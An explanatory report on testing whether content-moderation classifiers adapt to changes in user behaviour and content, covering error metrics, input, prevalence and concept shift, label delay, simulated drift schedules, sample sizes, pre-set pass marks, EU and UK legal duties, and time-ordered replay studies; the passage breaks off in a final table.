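# Simulating changes in user behaviour and content types to test whether a content-detection system adapts before deployment

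## What is being tested: detection systems, changing inputs and adaptation

A content-detection system decides which posts, messages, images or prompts break a rule. Social networks use these systems on what users upload, and AI companies use them on what people type into chatbots. The builders fit the system to content they have already collected, but both the content and the rules can change after launch. Users coin slang, spammers reword their messages, the company adds a video format, or a policy team rewrites the rule. A system that did well on launch day can then get steadily worse even if nobody changes it. Whether it recovers depends on how soon somebody notices and what data it can learn from. A team can find out some of this before launch by creating such changes on purpose, letting the system respond with the means it will have after launch, and measuring what happens.

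### One post's path through the system

Suppose someone uploads a photo with a caption that offers pills for sale. A classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, gives the post a score of 0.72, an estimate of the probability that it breaks the rule on drug sales. Separate software then compares the score with thresholds that engineers have set. It deletes posts that score above 0.95, lets through those below 0.40 and sends anything in between to a person. *How enforcement technology works* (2022), published by Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, describes the same division of work. One model makes the prediction, and a separate system chooses whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human review team.

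The pill advertisement now waits in a queue. Meta orders its queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Eventually a reviewer checks the post against the written policy, removes it and labels it with the policy it broke. That label also serves as training data, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). Some weeks later engineers retrain the classifier on this label and thousands of others, and the next caption with similar wording gets a higher score.

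Nearly every part of a detection system can change after launch. Engineers can move a threshold without retraining anything. For example, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes a January 2025 statement in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence" before removing content. The written policy, the number of reviewers and their training change too. The detection system is therefore the whole pipeline (classifier, threshold, policy, human review and the process for updating them), and a test of the classifier alone leaves out most of the ways a platform responds to problems.

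### Counting the errors

Rule-breaking content is rare in most streams, which makes error rates easy to misread. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of the social network Bluesky, reports that human annotators judged 2.7 percent of randomly chosen posts unsafe. At that rate, 10,000 posts would include 270 unsafe ones. A hypothetical system might catch 216 of them and wrongly flag 97 of the other 9,730 posts. Its false-positive rate would be about 1 percent, but about 31 percent of the posts it flagged would be safe.

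| | Breaks the rules | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 216 | 97 | 313 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 9,633 | 9,687 |
| Total | 270 | 9,730 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches, here 216 of 270, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, here 216 of 313, or 69 percent. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that the system wrongly flags, here 97 of 9,730, or 1 percent. Almost a third of the flags are wrong even though this rate is low, because permitted items outnumber rule-breaking ones 36 to one.

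Actual figures can be much worse than these. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's small Haiku model labelled 1.25 million comments from news sites and reached a recall of 0.651 with a false positive rate of 0.188. Since it flagged 22.3 percent of all comments, only about 22 percent of its flags can have matched the human labels. (Some of those mismatches are surely disagreements about what counts as toxic, and not plain mistakes.)

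Published platform figures often use other denominators. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) states that its technology finds more than 90 percent of the content Meta acts on before any user reports it. This is not recall, because the count leaves out posts that nobody found. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports, as "enforcement precision", that less than 0.1 percent of all content was wrongly removed. The denominator is everything that people posted, so the figure behaves much like a false positive rate. The same calculation for the invented system gives about 1 percent, while its precision is 69 percent.

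### Three kinds of shift

A shift is any difference between the inputs or labels used to build a system and those that come later. Here, x is a piece of content and y is its correct label.

In an input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the distribution of incoming content, p(x), changes while the rule for labelling it stays the same. For example, a platform might launch short videos with words drawn over the moving picture. The definition of a threat would not change, but a classifier trained on typed captions would not have learned to read threats in video frames. Moving a system from one product to another has the same effect. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which classifiers fine-tuned on social-media comments did poorly on chatbot inputs, where abuse more often takes the form of elaborate prompts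 meant to make the model break its rules.

A prevalence shift changes p(y), the share of content that breaks the rules, while each class looks the same as before. The usual example is a surge of spam in which ten times as much arrives, worded like last month's. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision changes. Annotators in the Bluesky study judged that 83.7 percent of the posts already labelled by Bluesky's own moderation were unsafe. On a test set with that share of unsafe posts, the invented system above would have a precision of 99.8 percent instead of 69 percent, even though the system itself would be no better.

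Prevalence also changes what a score means. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given post is spam equal the overall odds of spam multiplied by a factor that depends on how the post looks. When spam goes from 2.7 to 10 percent of the stream, the overall odds quadruple, and a borderline post that had a 30 percent chance of being spam now has about 63 percent. The old threshold is then in the wrong place, even though the post looks the same as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a pandemic raises the chance that a patient with given symptoms has the disease.

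Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) in which the same content deserves a different label because its meaning or the rule has changed. When the targets of a slur reclaim it, a sentence that reviewers rightly removed five years ago may be a friendly greeting today. Rewriting the policy has the same effect. Concept shift is the worst of the three for a system that learns from its archive, because the old labels are now wrong and more training on them makes the system less accurate.

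*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out the textbook definitions of distribution shift, which hold one quantity fixed while another changes. On a platform, however, spam may surge and arrive in a new format in the same week, and a change in labelling can look like a change in content. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the apparent rise to new reviewer training and workflows, which had changed how people labelled the samples. A system can also cause a shift itself, as when it blocks one wording and spammers move to another. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls this kind of shift auto-induced.

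The speed of a shift matters as much as its kind. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a shift by its width, the distance between its start and its completion. A policy that takes effect at midnight has a width of zero and counts as abrupt. In a gradual shift, the old and new situations coexist for a while, and the new one takes a growing share. The slur is an example of a gradual shift, since some people still use it as an insult while others greet their friends with it.

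### Robustness and adaptation

Robustness is how well the unchanged system performs after a shift. One of Meta's own examples makes a good test of it: a user takes a screenshot of a misleading image that moderators have already removed, and the copy now has a computer's menu bar across the top. If the matching software still recognises the image, the system has held up, and it has learned nothing in doing so. (Meta's example has a further twist, a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. Software that is too forgiving of small differences will remove that one as well.)

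A system adapts when it uses new information, such as labels, examples or a revised policy, to improve after a shift. Suppose drug sellers switch to a new code word and recall on their posts falls from 80 percent to 45. Users report some of the posts, reviewers label them, engineers add the word to a list of known terms and retrain the classifier, and three weeks later recall is back at 78 percent. The system adapted, although it was not robust to the new word. To tell how much of a recovery comes from adaptation, a tester can keep a frozen copy of the system and run it on the same posts. If the frozen copy improves too, the sellers have probably gone back to their old words.

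A fixed test set cannot track either property over time. If it consists of posts from before the code word appeared, the failing system scores 80 percent on it throughout. If it consists of later posts, a tester who uses it only once sees the 45 percent score but misses the recovery. The tester cannot simply reuse those posts after the update, because the system may have trained on them by then. A fair test therefore needs an adaptation pool, a set of shifted examples that the system is allowed to learn from, kept apart from the examples on which it is scored.

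*A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) points out that randomly dividing data into training and test sets can mask change over time, because posts from after the change end up in both sets. Comparisons between models may also become outdated. Kath and colleagues cite an audit in which scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, varied enough between dates to change the models' ranking.

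### Label delay

Most of the three weeks in the code-word example was spent waiting for labels. Label delay is the time between an item's arrival and the moment its correct label is known. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes immediate, delayed and infinite delay (the label never comes). All three occur in moderation, and the waits are uneven. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that labels with more human oversight varied more in their timing than automated ones. However, the study used the delay itself as a sign of human involvement, so this result is partly a product of its method.

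*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how late labels affect accuracy on streams of images. At each step, the model classified a new batch and then received the labels for a batch from some steps earlier. On one large photo stream, accuracy was 20.2 percent with no delay and 11.7 percent with a delay of 100 steps. About half of that loss had already appeared at a delay of ten steps, or 1,280 images. More computing recovered part of the gap. None of the twelve existing methods tested for learning from the newest images without labels beat simply training on the late labels with the same amount of computing. Training on the old labelled images that most resembled the new arrivals did help.

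The percentages are for photographs and should not be applied to abusive posts, but the same mechanism applies. If a spam wave lasts two days and review takes three, the labels arrive after the wave has ended. The delay therefore limits the adaptation budget, which is the labels, time, computing and reviewer hours that a system may use to respond to a shift. Extra computing alone will not remove this limit.

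*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes late labels from missing ones. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decision or the label itself, performance estimates merely lag. If either affects which items get labelled, the estimates are biased. Moderation has this second problem because a queue ordered by likelihood of violation sends reviewers the posts that the classifier already suspects. Posts with the new code word score low, so hardly any are reviewed and labelled, and measured performance looks fine. Drift detectors, the statistical procedures that raise an alarm when data or errors appear to change, also miss these errors if they count only errors among labelled items. Reviewing a small random sample of all posts would address this, but at 2.7 percent prevalence a reviewer reads about 37 posts for each violation.

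### What the systems are made of in 2026

For years the standard component was a fine-tuned classifier, a fairly small language model, such as BERT, that engineers train further on thousands of hand-labelled examples. It is fast and cheap to run, but it handles sarcasm and coded language poorly, and updating it to detect something new requires new labels and more training. In a survey from Google, Kath and colleagues describe how large language models (LLMs) are now used alongside it at every stage, from producing training labels to auditing past decisions.

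An LLM can read the written policy along with the post and judge whether the post breaks it. Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety models, accepts a new rule in its prompt, such as a ban on any mention of cryptocurrency, without retraining. This partly avoids label delay, since an engineer who knows about a new code word can add it to the prompt. Someone still has to know about the code word, and checking that the change worked still requires labels. Policy-reading models are also slower and more expensive, and they can classify the same sentence as harmful under one prompt and neutral under another.

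Many designs therefore combine a small classifier, which scans everything, with an LLM, which handles the doubtful cases. Some also involve human reviewers. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested five ways of combining LLM output with reviewers' judgment, including filtering out clearly harmless posts and pointing to possible reviewer errors. Some designs also include a searchable store of known terms, so that a new slang word takes effect as soon as somebody adds it. Kath and colleagues write that updating such a store lets a system adapt instantly. The update is instant, but somebody still has to measure whether recall recovers and how many harmless uses of the word the system now flags. There is little evidence from real operation. In fraud detection, *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety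 Workflows* (2026) found plenty of work on detection and much less on deployment, especially on latency, cost and calibration.

Large platforms are already moving review work to LLMs. Google's older ad-review models needed vast datasets and were slow to adapt, and the company now uses LLMs built on Gemini, according to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 ads safety report*. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside review firms (Meta, 2026). It promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to switch only where the new systems had consistently beaten the existing ones in all its tests. By mid-2026 LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and the company planned to reach nine in ten for some content types by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead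 of human reviewers* (2026).

Meta says its systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays a Guardian report in which employees describe wrongful removals, trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and some teams at half their former size. Both accounts could be accurate, since average performance over all content can improve while performance in a few languages gets worse. Meta's moderation models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, heise online reports. As the models take over more reviews, there are fewer new human decisions to correct them when a word changes its meaning.

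## Choosing which changes to simulate and what counts as passing

A test specification states what changes, which kind of shift it is, how fast it happens, how severe it is, which part of the traffic it affects and whether it recurs. "Users will find new words" is a reasonable worry, but it is too vague to test until the tester knows which words, on which posts, how quickly they spread and how badly the classifier does on them. "We are launching voice notes" sounds more definite but leaves almost as many details unspecified.

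### From a worry to a specification

Here is how the two worries might look once a team has written them down. The figures are invented.

| | "Users will find new words" | "We are launching voice notes" |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Drug sellers replace five drug names with made-up words | Users send recordings, and the classifier reads an automatic transcript |
| Kind of shift | Input shift | Input shift |
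| Speed | From none to most drug-sale posts in ten days | A jump on launch day, then slow growth for two months |
| Severity | Recall on the affected posts falls from 80 to 45 percent if nobody updates the system | Unknown until the first run |
| Part of the traffic | English drug-sale posts, 5 percent of all violations | Group chats in three launch languages |
| Recurrence | New words every few months | None, since the format stays |

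Severity can be measured by how much of the content changes or by how much performance a frozen copy of the system loses, and the two measures can disagree. In *RCCDA*, Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025) saw them disagree when they tested rules for deciding when to update a model. Their product-review classifier lost little accuracy when the subject changed. A version trained on restaurant reviews was right on 78.1 percent of book reviews, against 81.7 percent for a version trained on book reviews. Some of the rules almost never updated the model and still finished within about two points of the best one. A shift this mild cannot separate a system that adapts from one that does nothing, so it is worth running the frozen copy first to see whether the change lowers its performance.

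It matters which part of the traffic a test measures because an average can hide a failure in one part. If drug sales make up 5 percent of violations and recall on them drops by 35 points, recall over all violations drops by only 1.75 points, which few tests could detect. The test posts should also resemble the product's own traffic. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same gap between public datasets and chatbot prompts as Kath and colleagues when they built an early OpenAI moderation classifier, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. The real prompts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the language model to imitate.

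### Common changes and how to produce them

Testers have four main ways to produce a change. They can replay archived posts in date order, inject controlled changes into real data, build a test set for content the system has never seen, or simulate users who react to the system.

| Change | Example | Type of shift | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User behaviour** | | | |
| Slang | A new code word for a drug | Input shift, or concept shift if an ordinary word takes on the new meaning | Injection, or replay if the archive holds earlier slang |
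| New targets | Abuse turns to a group that the training posts rarely mention | Input shift | Injection |
| Evasion | Sellers misspell words until a post gets through | Input shift that the system itself causes | Simulated users |
| Volume | Ten times as much spam, worded as before | Prevalence shift | Injection by changing the mix, or replay of a past wave |
| Reporting habits | Fewer users report posts after a button moves | A shift in which posts get labels, even if the posts stay the same | Simulated users, or replay with some reports removed |
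| **Content** | | | |
| Format | Voice notes, or text over moving video | Input shift | New test set |
| Language | Launch in a country with a new language | Input shift, often with a prevalence shift | New test set |
| AI-generated media | Realistic pictures of events that never happened | Input shift, plus concept shift if the policy changes to cover them | New test set |
| New harm category | The platform bans something it used to allow | Concept shift | New test set, plus an archive relabelled under the new rule |

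The type of shift affects what the tester has to prepare. If drug sellers invent a code word, the tester can swap it into old drug-sale posts and keep their labels. But if sellers borrow an ordinary word such as "snow", some sentences that reviewers rightly permitted last year now advertise drugs, while others are still about the weather. Someone has to relabel the sentences containing that word, and the test needs plenty of harmless ones.

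When people stop reporting posts, a system that learns from those reports gets fewer labels, or labels from a different sort of user, and may then take longer to recover from some other change. Reporting habits are easy to leave out of a simulation because the posts themselves don't change. It makes sense to test a fall in reporting together with new slang rather than by itself.

No team can simulate every change at every speed. Teams can usually find the content changes and their dates in product plans, and many of the changes in user behaviour in records of past incidents. They then choose which to simulate by judging how likely each change is and how much harm would follow if the system missed it.

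### Why the schedule matters

The same new content can arrive overnight or over a year, and a system that copes with one may fail on the other. Piaseczny and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers on one style of picture, such as photographs, and then replacing parts of the data with cartoons, sketches or paintings according to a schedule. Each run lasted 250 time steps, and the system was allowed an average of one update every ten steps. They call the change concept drift, but in this report's terms it is an input shift, because the correct label for a sketch of a dog is still "dog".

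Three of the update rules show the contrast best. One updates the model every tenth step. Another, an alarm rule, updates it when the current loss (a measure of the model's error) exceeds the highest loss of the previous 40 steps by 10 percent, provided some of the update budget is left. The third, RCCDA, is proposed by Piaseczny and colleagues. It estimates the benefit of an update from how far the current loss is above the lowest loss so far and how much it has risen since the previous step. It also keeps a running total that grows with each update and shrinks a little at every step. RCCDA updates the model only when the estimated benefit exceeds a threshold that rises with this total.

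| Schedule | How the new pictures arrive | Every tenth step | Alarm rule | RCCDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | Most of the data changes within three steps, twice per run | 65.1 | 67.4 | 72.8 |
| Step | Nothing until step 60, then 0.4 percent of the data per step, rising to 0.8 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Wave | 3.2 percent per step for 30 steps, then 70 quiet steps, repeated | 61.0 | 54.5 | 67.0 |
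| Constant | 1.6 percent per step throughout, with a new style every 50 steps | 48.4 | 45.5 | 54.1 |
| Seasonal | Back and forth between photographs and sketches, at 0.1 to 1.6 percent per step | 57.9 | 58.2 | 63.4 |

The figures are average accuracy in percent over the whole run. The name "step" can be misleading, because the rate of change goes up in steps while the content itself changes slowly. With a pass mark of 65 percent, the alarm rule passes on the burst and step schedules and fails on all the others. It nearly ties with RCCDA on the step schedule and comes last of the study's five rules on the wave schedule.

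The way the alarm rule works suggests a reason. In a wave, the loss and its 40-step maximum rise gradually together, so the current loss is seldom 10 percent above that maximum. RCCDA compares the current loss with the lowest loss so far, so small increases add up until they justify an update. Piaseczny and colleagues likewise observe that the alarm rule reacts strongly to sharp drops and fails to update when the data change slowly. This does not explain the result on the step schedule, where the data change even more slowly. Part of the reason is probably that less of the data had changed. If each replacement picks items at random, about 79 percent of the original pictures are left at step 120 of the step schedule, compared with 38 percent after the first wave.

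Two features of the experiment make its results more favourable than a moderation team should expect. Every rule was given the true loss at each step, which a platform with a three-week label delay does not have. Piaseczny and colleagues also tuned RCCDA's constants to the schedule, which an operator does not know in advance. They used one setting for burst and step and a different one for each of the other three. A fair test before launch runs one fixed configuration through all the schedules and repeats each schedule, because results varied a lot between runs. The alarm rule's results varied by 7 to 15 points either way on the four main schedules.

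Real events can guide the choice. *Crisis response protocol*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, defines a crisis as a serious threat to public safety that very likely results from, or leads to, a significant increase in relevant content. Such an increase is a burst, and usually a prevalence shift as well. Slang tends to spread more like a wave. Scams tied to tax deadlines or holidays are seasonal, so simulating them means considering recurrence.

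A system that adapts well to the newest content can lose accuracy on older content. Piaseczny and colleagues tested this in a further experiment by bringing back earlier styles. A model that started on cartoons classified 80 percent of them correctly, but only 20 percent after it had adapted to photographs. When old pictures made up a fifth of the training data, the model still classified 64 percent of cartoons correctly, but its accuracy on photographs was about six and a half points lower. A test that ends once the system has adapted to the new content would therefore give a higher score to the model trained without old pictures. If a change is likely to recur, the test schedule has to run long enough for the old content to return.

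### How many examples a test needs

Rare categories make all of this take much more reviewing. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04 percent of sampled prompts to OpenAI's models and hateful threats in 0.017 percent. A tester sampling at random would need about 250,000 prompts (100 ÷ 0.0004) to find 100 natural examples of self-harm, and almost 590,000 to find 100 hateful threats. At 30 seconds a prompt, one reviewer would need about 2,080 hours, roughly a working year, to read the 250,000.

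And 100 examples do not pin recall down very well. If the true recall is p and the test has n rule-breaking items, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 200 items and a measured recall of 85 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1275 / 200), or about 5 percentage points. The confidence interval therefore runs from about 80 to 90 percent.

| Rule-breaking items | Margin at recall 0.85 | Prompts to sample at 0.04 percent |
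|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 points | 125,000 |
| 100 | 7 points | 250,000 |
| 200 | 5 points | 500,000 |
| 800 | 2.5 points | 2,000,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Comparisons also need more items than single measurements do. If a tester measures recall before and after a change on two separate sets of 200, the margin on the difference is about 7 points. Running the frozen and updated systems on the same posts usually gives a more precise comparison, because both are tested on the same hard cases. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Two hundred rewordings of ten original posts provide far less information than 200 independent posts, which a tester who generates variants by machine can easily forget.

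Testers can find rare content more efficiently by choosing which items to sample. OpenAI sampled some of its production data at random, some from prompts that the current model scored highly, and some from prompts where the model was least certain. This increased the number of rule-breaking examples up to 22-fold. The method is very useful for training, but it biases recall estimates in the same way as a review queue ordered by likelihood of violation. Testers can correct for this by recording each item's chance of selection and weighting the results, as long as the sample also includes some low-scoring prompts. They can also write synthetic examples, as OpenAI did for self-harm, but having many of these doesn't show that they match what users write.

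The false positive rate is much easier to measure because permitted content is plentiful. With 10,000 permitted posts and a rate of 1 percent, the margin of error is 0.2 percentage points.

### Setting the pass mark before the run

Suppose the team with the code-word problem agrees on the following requirements, each of which rules out an easy way to pass. The numbers are again invented. Fourteen days after the words appear, recall on the affected posts must be at least 75 percent. The false positive rate may not exceed 1.2 percent over all permitted posts, or 5 percent on harmless posts that contain the new words, such as a parent's warning or a news report. The system may use up to 2,000 new labels. It may wrongly flag no more than 2 percent of permitted posts in any language or dialect.

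Without a limit on false positives, the system could quickly recover its recall by flagging every post that contains one of the words. Even small increases in the false positive rate matter at scale. On a platform with 10 million posts a day, of which 2.7 percent break the rules, an increase from 1 to 1.2 percent means about 19,500 more wrongly flagged posts a day.

The deadline and the label budget should be set together, because almost any system recovers with enough time and labels. The budget should also match what reviewers will have in practice. If 2.7 percent of posts break the rules and a twentieth of those are drug sales, a reviewer has to read about 740 random posts to find one drug sale, and the whole budget of 2,000 labels would find about three. The team therefore also has to specify how the system will find posts to label, such as through user reports or a search for the new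 words, and the test has to use the same method.

Each group has its own limit because a system can have a good average and still make a serious error that affects a few people. Markov and colleagues report that an early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Such an error barely changes the overall false positive rate, so measuring it requires a separate sample for each group. A sample of 500 permitted posts is too small, because at a false positive rate of 1 percent it would contain about five errors, with a margin of error of roughly 0.9 percentage points. With 5,000 posts, the margin is below 0.3 points.

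The team must also say whether the pass mark applies to the measured recall or to the lower end of its margin of error. A system with a true recall of exactly 75 percent will measure 75 or higher about half the time. Requiring the lower end to clear 75 is safer, but good systems will then fail if the test is small. With 200 affected posts, a measured recall of 78 percent has a lower end of about 72 and fails. With 800 posts, the lower end is just above 75, so the same result passes.

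The team has to fix all of this in advance, because a tester who has seen the results can nearly always find a way to interpret them as a pass. The deadline is the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose the standard is 75 percent recall, true recall is stuck at 72 percent, and the team measures it on 200 fresh posts every day for two weeks. If the team may stop on the first good day, the system has an over 90 percent chance of passing, even though its true recall never met the standard. Choosing among schedules, groups or thresholds after seeing the results causes the same problem, since with enough options at least one will look fine. The team should still examine the results afterwards in any way it likes, but a new criterion needs a new run on new posts.

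Whether 75 percent is good enough depends on how much harm missed posts and wrongful removals do and on how well the present system performs, so statistics alone cannot settle it. Meta promised to switch to AI review only where it consistently beat the existing systems, which is a relative standard. With such a standard, nobody needs to defend an absolute number, but the bar is low if the existing system is poor.

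### When the law requires an assessment

European and British law both require some platforms to assess risks before certain changes. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they deploy functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The European Commission's summary omits the word "critical", which makes the duty sound broader than it is. The full text that the Council of the European Union (2022) released before signature limits the duty to designated services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must consider how their content moderation systems affect the risks, along with deliberate manipulation of the service and regional or linguistic differences. They must also keep the supporting documents for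 at least three years, which is another reason to write a dated specification.

The British duty has no such size threshold. Section 9 of the Online Safety Act 2023 applies to all regulated services on which users share content with each other. Before "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation", the provider must assess how the change would affect the risk from illegal content. Ofcom's *Risk assessment guidance and risk profiles* lists new functions, altered reporting tools, a different moderation process and anything that materially weakens existing safeguards among the signs of a significant change. Minor or routine changes do not count, though a change that is minor on a small service may be significant on a large one. Launching voice notes would probably qualify, and replacing reviewers with a language model might too. Ofcom consulted on an updated draft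 of this guidance in March and April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on Draft Updated Risk Assessment Guidance* (2026).

Both of these triggers apply to changes the provider makes. When users invent a code word, the provider has not launched anything, so the change falls under the general duties, which are to carry out a yearly assessment in the EU and to keep the assessment up to date in the UK.

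Neither Article 34 nor section 9 prescribes a simulated test or sets a minimum recall, a maximum false positive rate or a deadline for recovery. The EU law only lists testing algorithmic systems among the measures platforms may take to reduce risks.

The UK comes closer to a standard for detectors of terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology against this content, and the technology must first meet minimum standards of accuracy. The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Ofcom's May draft, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), sets pass marks for the quality of the developer's evidence. A technology needs at least 80 out of 100 for its performance evaluation, 40 for every other objective,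 and 60 both overall and for each of four broader principles. Developers must report the false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum for it and no minimum for recall.

The draft includes performance over time and responses to new threats. In its sample audit questions, Ofcom also asks for tests on data unlike the training data and for studies that follow performance for at least six months, preferably more than a year. Each answer earns five points, one point or none. The performance objective has five sample questions, so a developer with full marks on four of them would reach 80 without a long-term study, although a separate objective covers consistency over time and has its own minimum of 40. Ofcom's earlier *Technology notices consultation* had also set out an additional stage of independent performance testing, but the regulator decided against making such tests mandatory, according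 to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

Detecting unfamiliar material is also becoming a regulatory expectation. In a November 2026 update to *Online Safety* (2025), Ofcom recommended that certain services use technology that can find previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. The measure still has to go through Parliament, and Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on similar technology for a wider range of harms.

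## Replaying past data in time order

A team that has kept its old posts, with their dates and labels, can test a system on changes that have already happened. The team starts the system at a past date, gives it only the data available then, and feeds it the later posts in order. Financial analysts test trading rules in much the same way and call it backtesting.

### How a replay works

Suppose the team has posts from 2024 and 2025, and labels usually take three weeks.

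1. Sort the posts by arrival date, and note for each one when its label became known.
2. Train the classifier and set the thresholds with only the labels known by the end of 2024.
3. Let the system score the posts from the first week of 2025, and record its recall and false positive rate for that week.
4. Release the labels that became known during that week, most of which belong to posts from about three weeks earlier.
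5. Let the system update within its adaptation budget, then move on to the second week.

After 52 rounds, the team has 52 sets of scores, all for posts that the system had not yet learned from. Running a frozen copy of the system on the same posts shows how much the updates helped. The team needs every label to calculate the scores, but the system may use only the released ones.

The labels need care because an archive often keeps only the final decision. Reviewers may have permitted a post in March and removed it in June, once they knew the code word. The system should learn from the March label in March, but the tester should score it against the June label. Using a language model to fill in missing labels can reintroduce hindsight. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, warn that these models tend to treat words that are purely offensive today as if they had always been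 so. Engineers can also introduce hindsight through the prompt, since one written in 2026 may list code words that nobody knew in early 2025.

Replaying past data in time order requires reliable dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to make time coverage their first criterion when choosing a dataset, since no test procedure can recover missing dates.

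### Three rules from malware research

The usual alternative, a random split, puts posts from the test weeks and later into the training set, so the system trains on posts that would not yet be available in real use.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much time order matters for detectors of malicious Android apps, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. Detectors were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. With random splits, the detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of similar apps, and a random split puts at least one member of nearly every family into the training set.

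They set three rules for a fair test:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- Within each test window, the malicious and the harmless items must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android functions they use.
- The share of malicious items in the test must match the share in real life.

Breaking the third rule can hide a failure. A version of MaMaDroid trained mostly on malware had an F1 of 0.30 when 10% of the later apps it was tested on were malicious, and 0.96 when 90% were.

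To compare detectors over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues average the scores of neighbouring windows. With N windows and a score f<sub>k</sub> in window k, the area under time is

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f<sub>k</sub> + f<sub>k+1</sub>) / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1.

The scores for each window are more useful than the single number for judging adaptation, though the single number is handy for ranking. A system that scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8 has the same area, 0.6, as one that scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, even though the first has recovered and the second is still getting worse.

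In the same replay, Drebin's area over 24 months was 0.58 without updates. Updating it with labels for the 1 percent of each month's apps it was least certain about, 709 apps in total, raised the area to 0.71. Using labels for all 71,988 apps raised it to 0.82. Pendlebury and colleagues cite 80 apps a day as a typical company's labelling capacity, at which rate 709 apps take nine days and the full set takes 900. The gains in area are probably optimistic, because the detectors received settled labels every month, whereas antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

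Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and five years. Scores again fell when the apps were replayed in time order, from 0.85 to 0.47 for Drebin and from 0.84 to 0.36 for a neural network that used the same features. In the earlier two-year test, the neural network had beaten Drebin by 0.64 to 0.58. The newer study used a different sample and fewer features, so the longer period may not be the only reason the ranking reversed. Still, a two-year replay is a poor basis for choosing a system that will be used for four years.

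### News comments and rumours

In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) applied time-ordered testing to moderation. A large German newspaper gave them 256,173 reader comments from November 2018 to June 2020, including the 16,850 that its moderators had rejected. They trained one classifier on comments from the first year only and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, then tested both on the same comments from the last eight months.

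Overall, F1 was 0.590 for the classifier trained on the first year and 0.632 for the one that had also seen comments from the test period. By June 2020 the scores were 0.473 and 0.572. The gap grew from 0.04 in November to 0.12 in March, when the pandemic made words such as "corona" and "lockdown" common in the comments. Both classifiers got worse, so never having seen the new words can't explain all of the decline, and comparing the two is more informative than following either one alone.

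In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues split the archive into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all the others. F1 dropped by up to 0.31 on later blocks, but hardly at all on earlier ones. They suggest this is because later comments still mention old news stories. Testing on older data is therefore a poor substitute for testing on newer data.

Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, found much larger gaps in rumour detection. They fine-tuned BERT on four public datasets from Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo. On one of them, Twitter 15, F1 fell from 0.88 with random splits to 0.53, close to guessing, with splits in time order.

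Removing near-copies before the random split would have barely narrowed the gap between BERT's random-split and time-order accuracy. In the random split, 35 of the 149 test posts differed from a training post by only a few words, and BERT got all 35 right. It also got 102 of the other 114 right, or 89 percent, compared with 57 percent of all test posts in time order. Those 114 posts presumably shared topics with the training set, if not wording.

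| Study | Detector and data | Training data overlap the test period | Training data are all earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin, Android apps | 0.91 | 0.58 |
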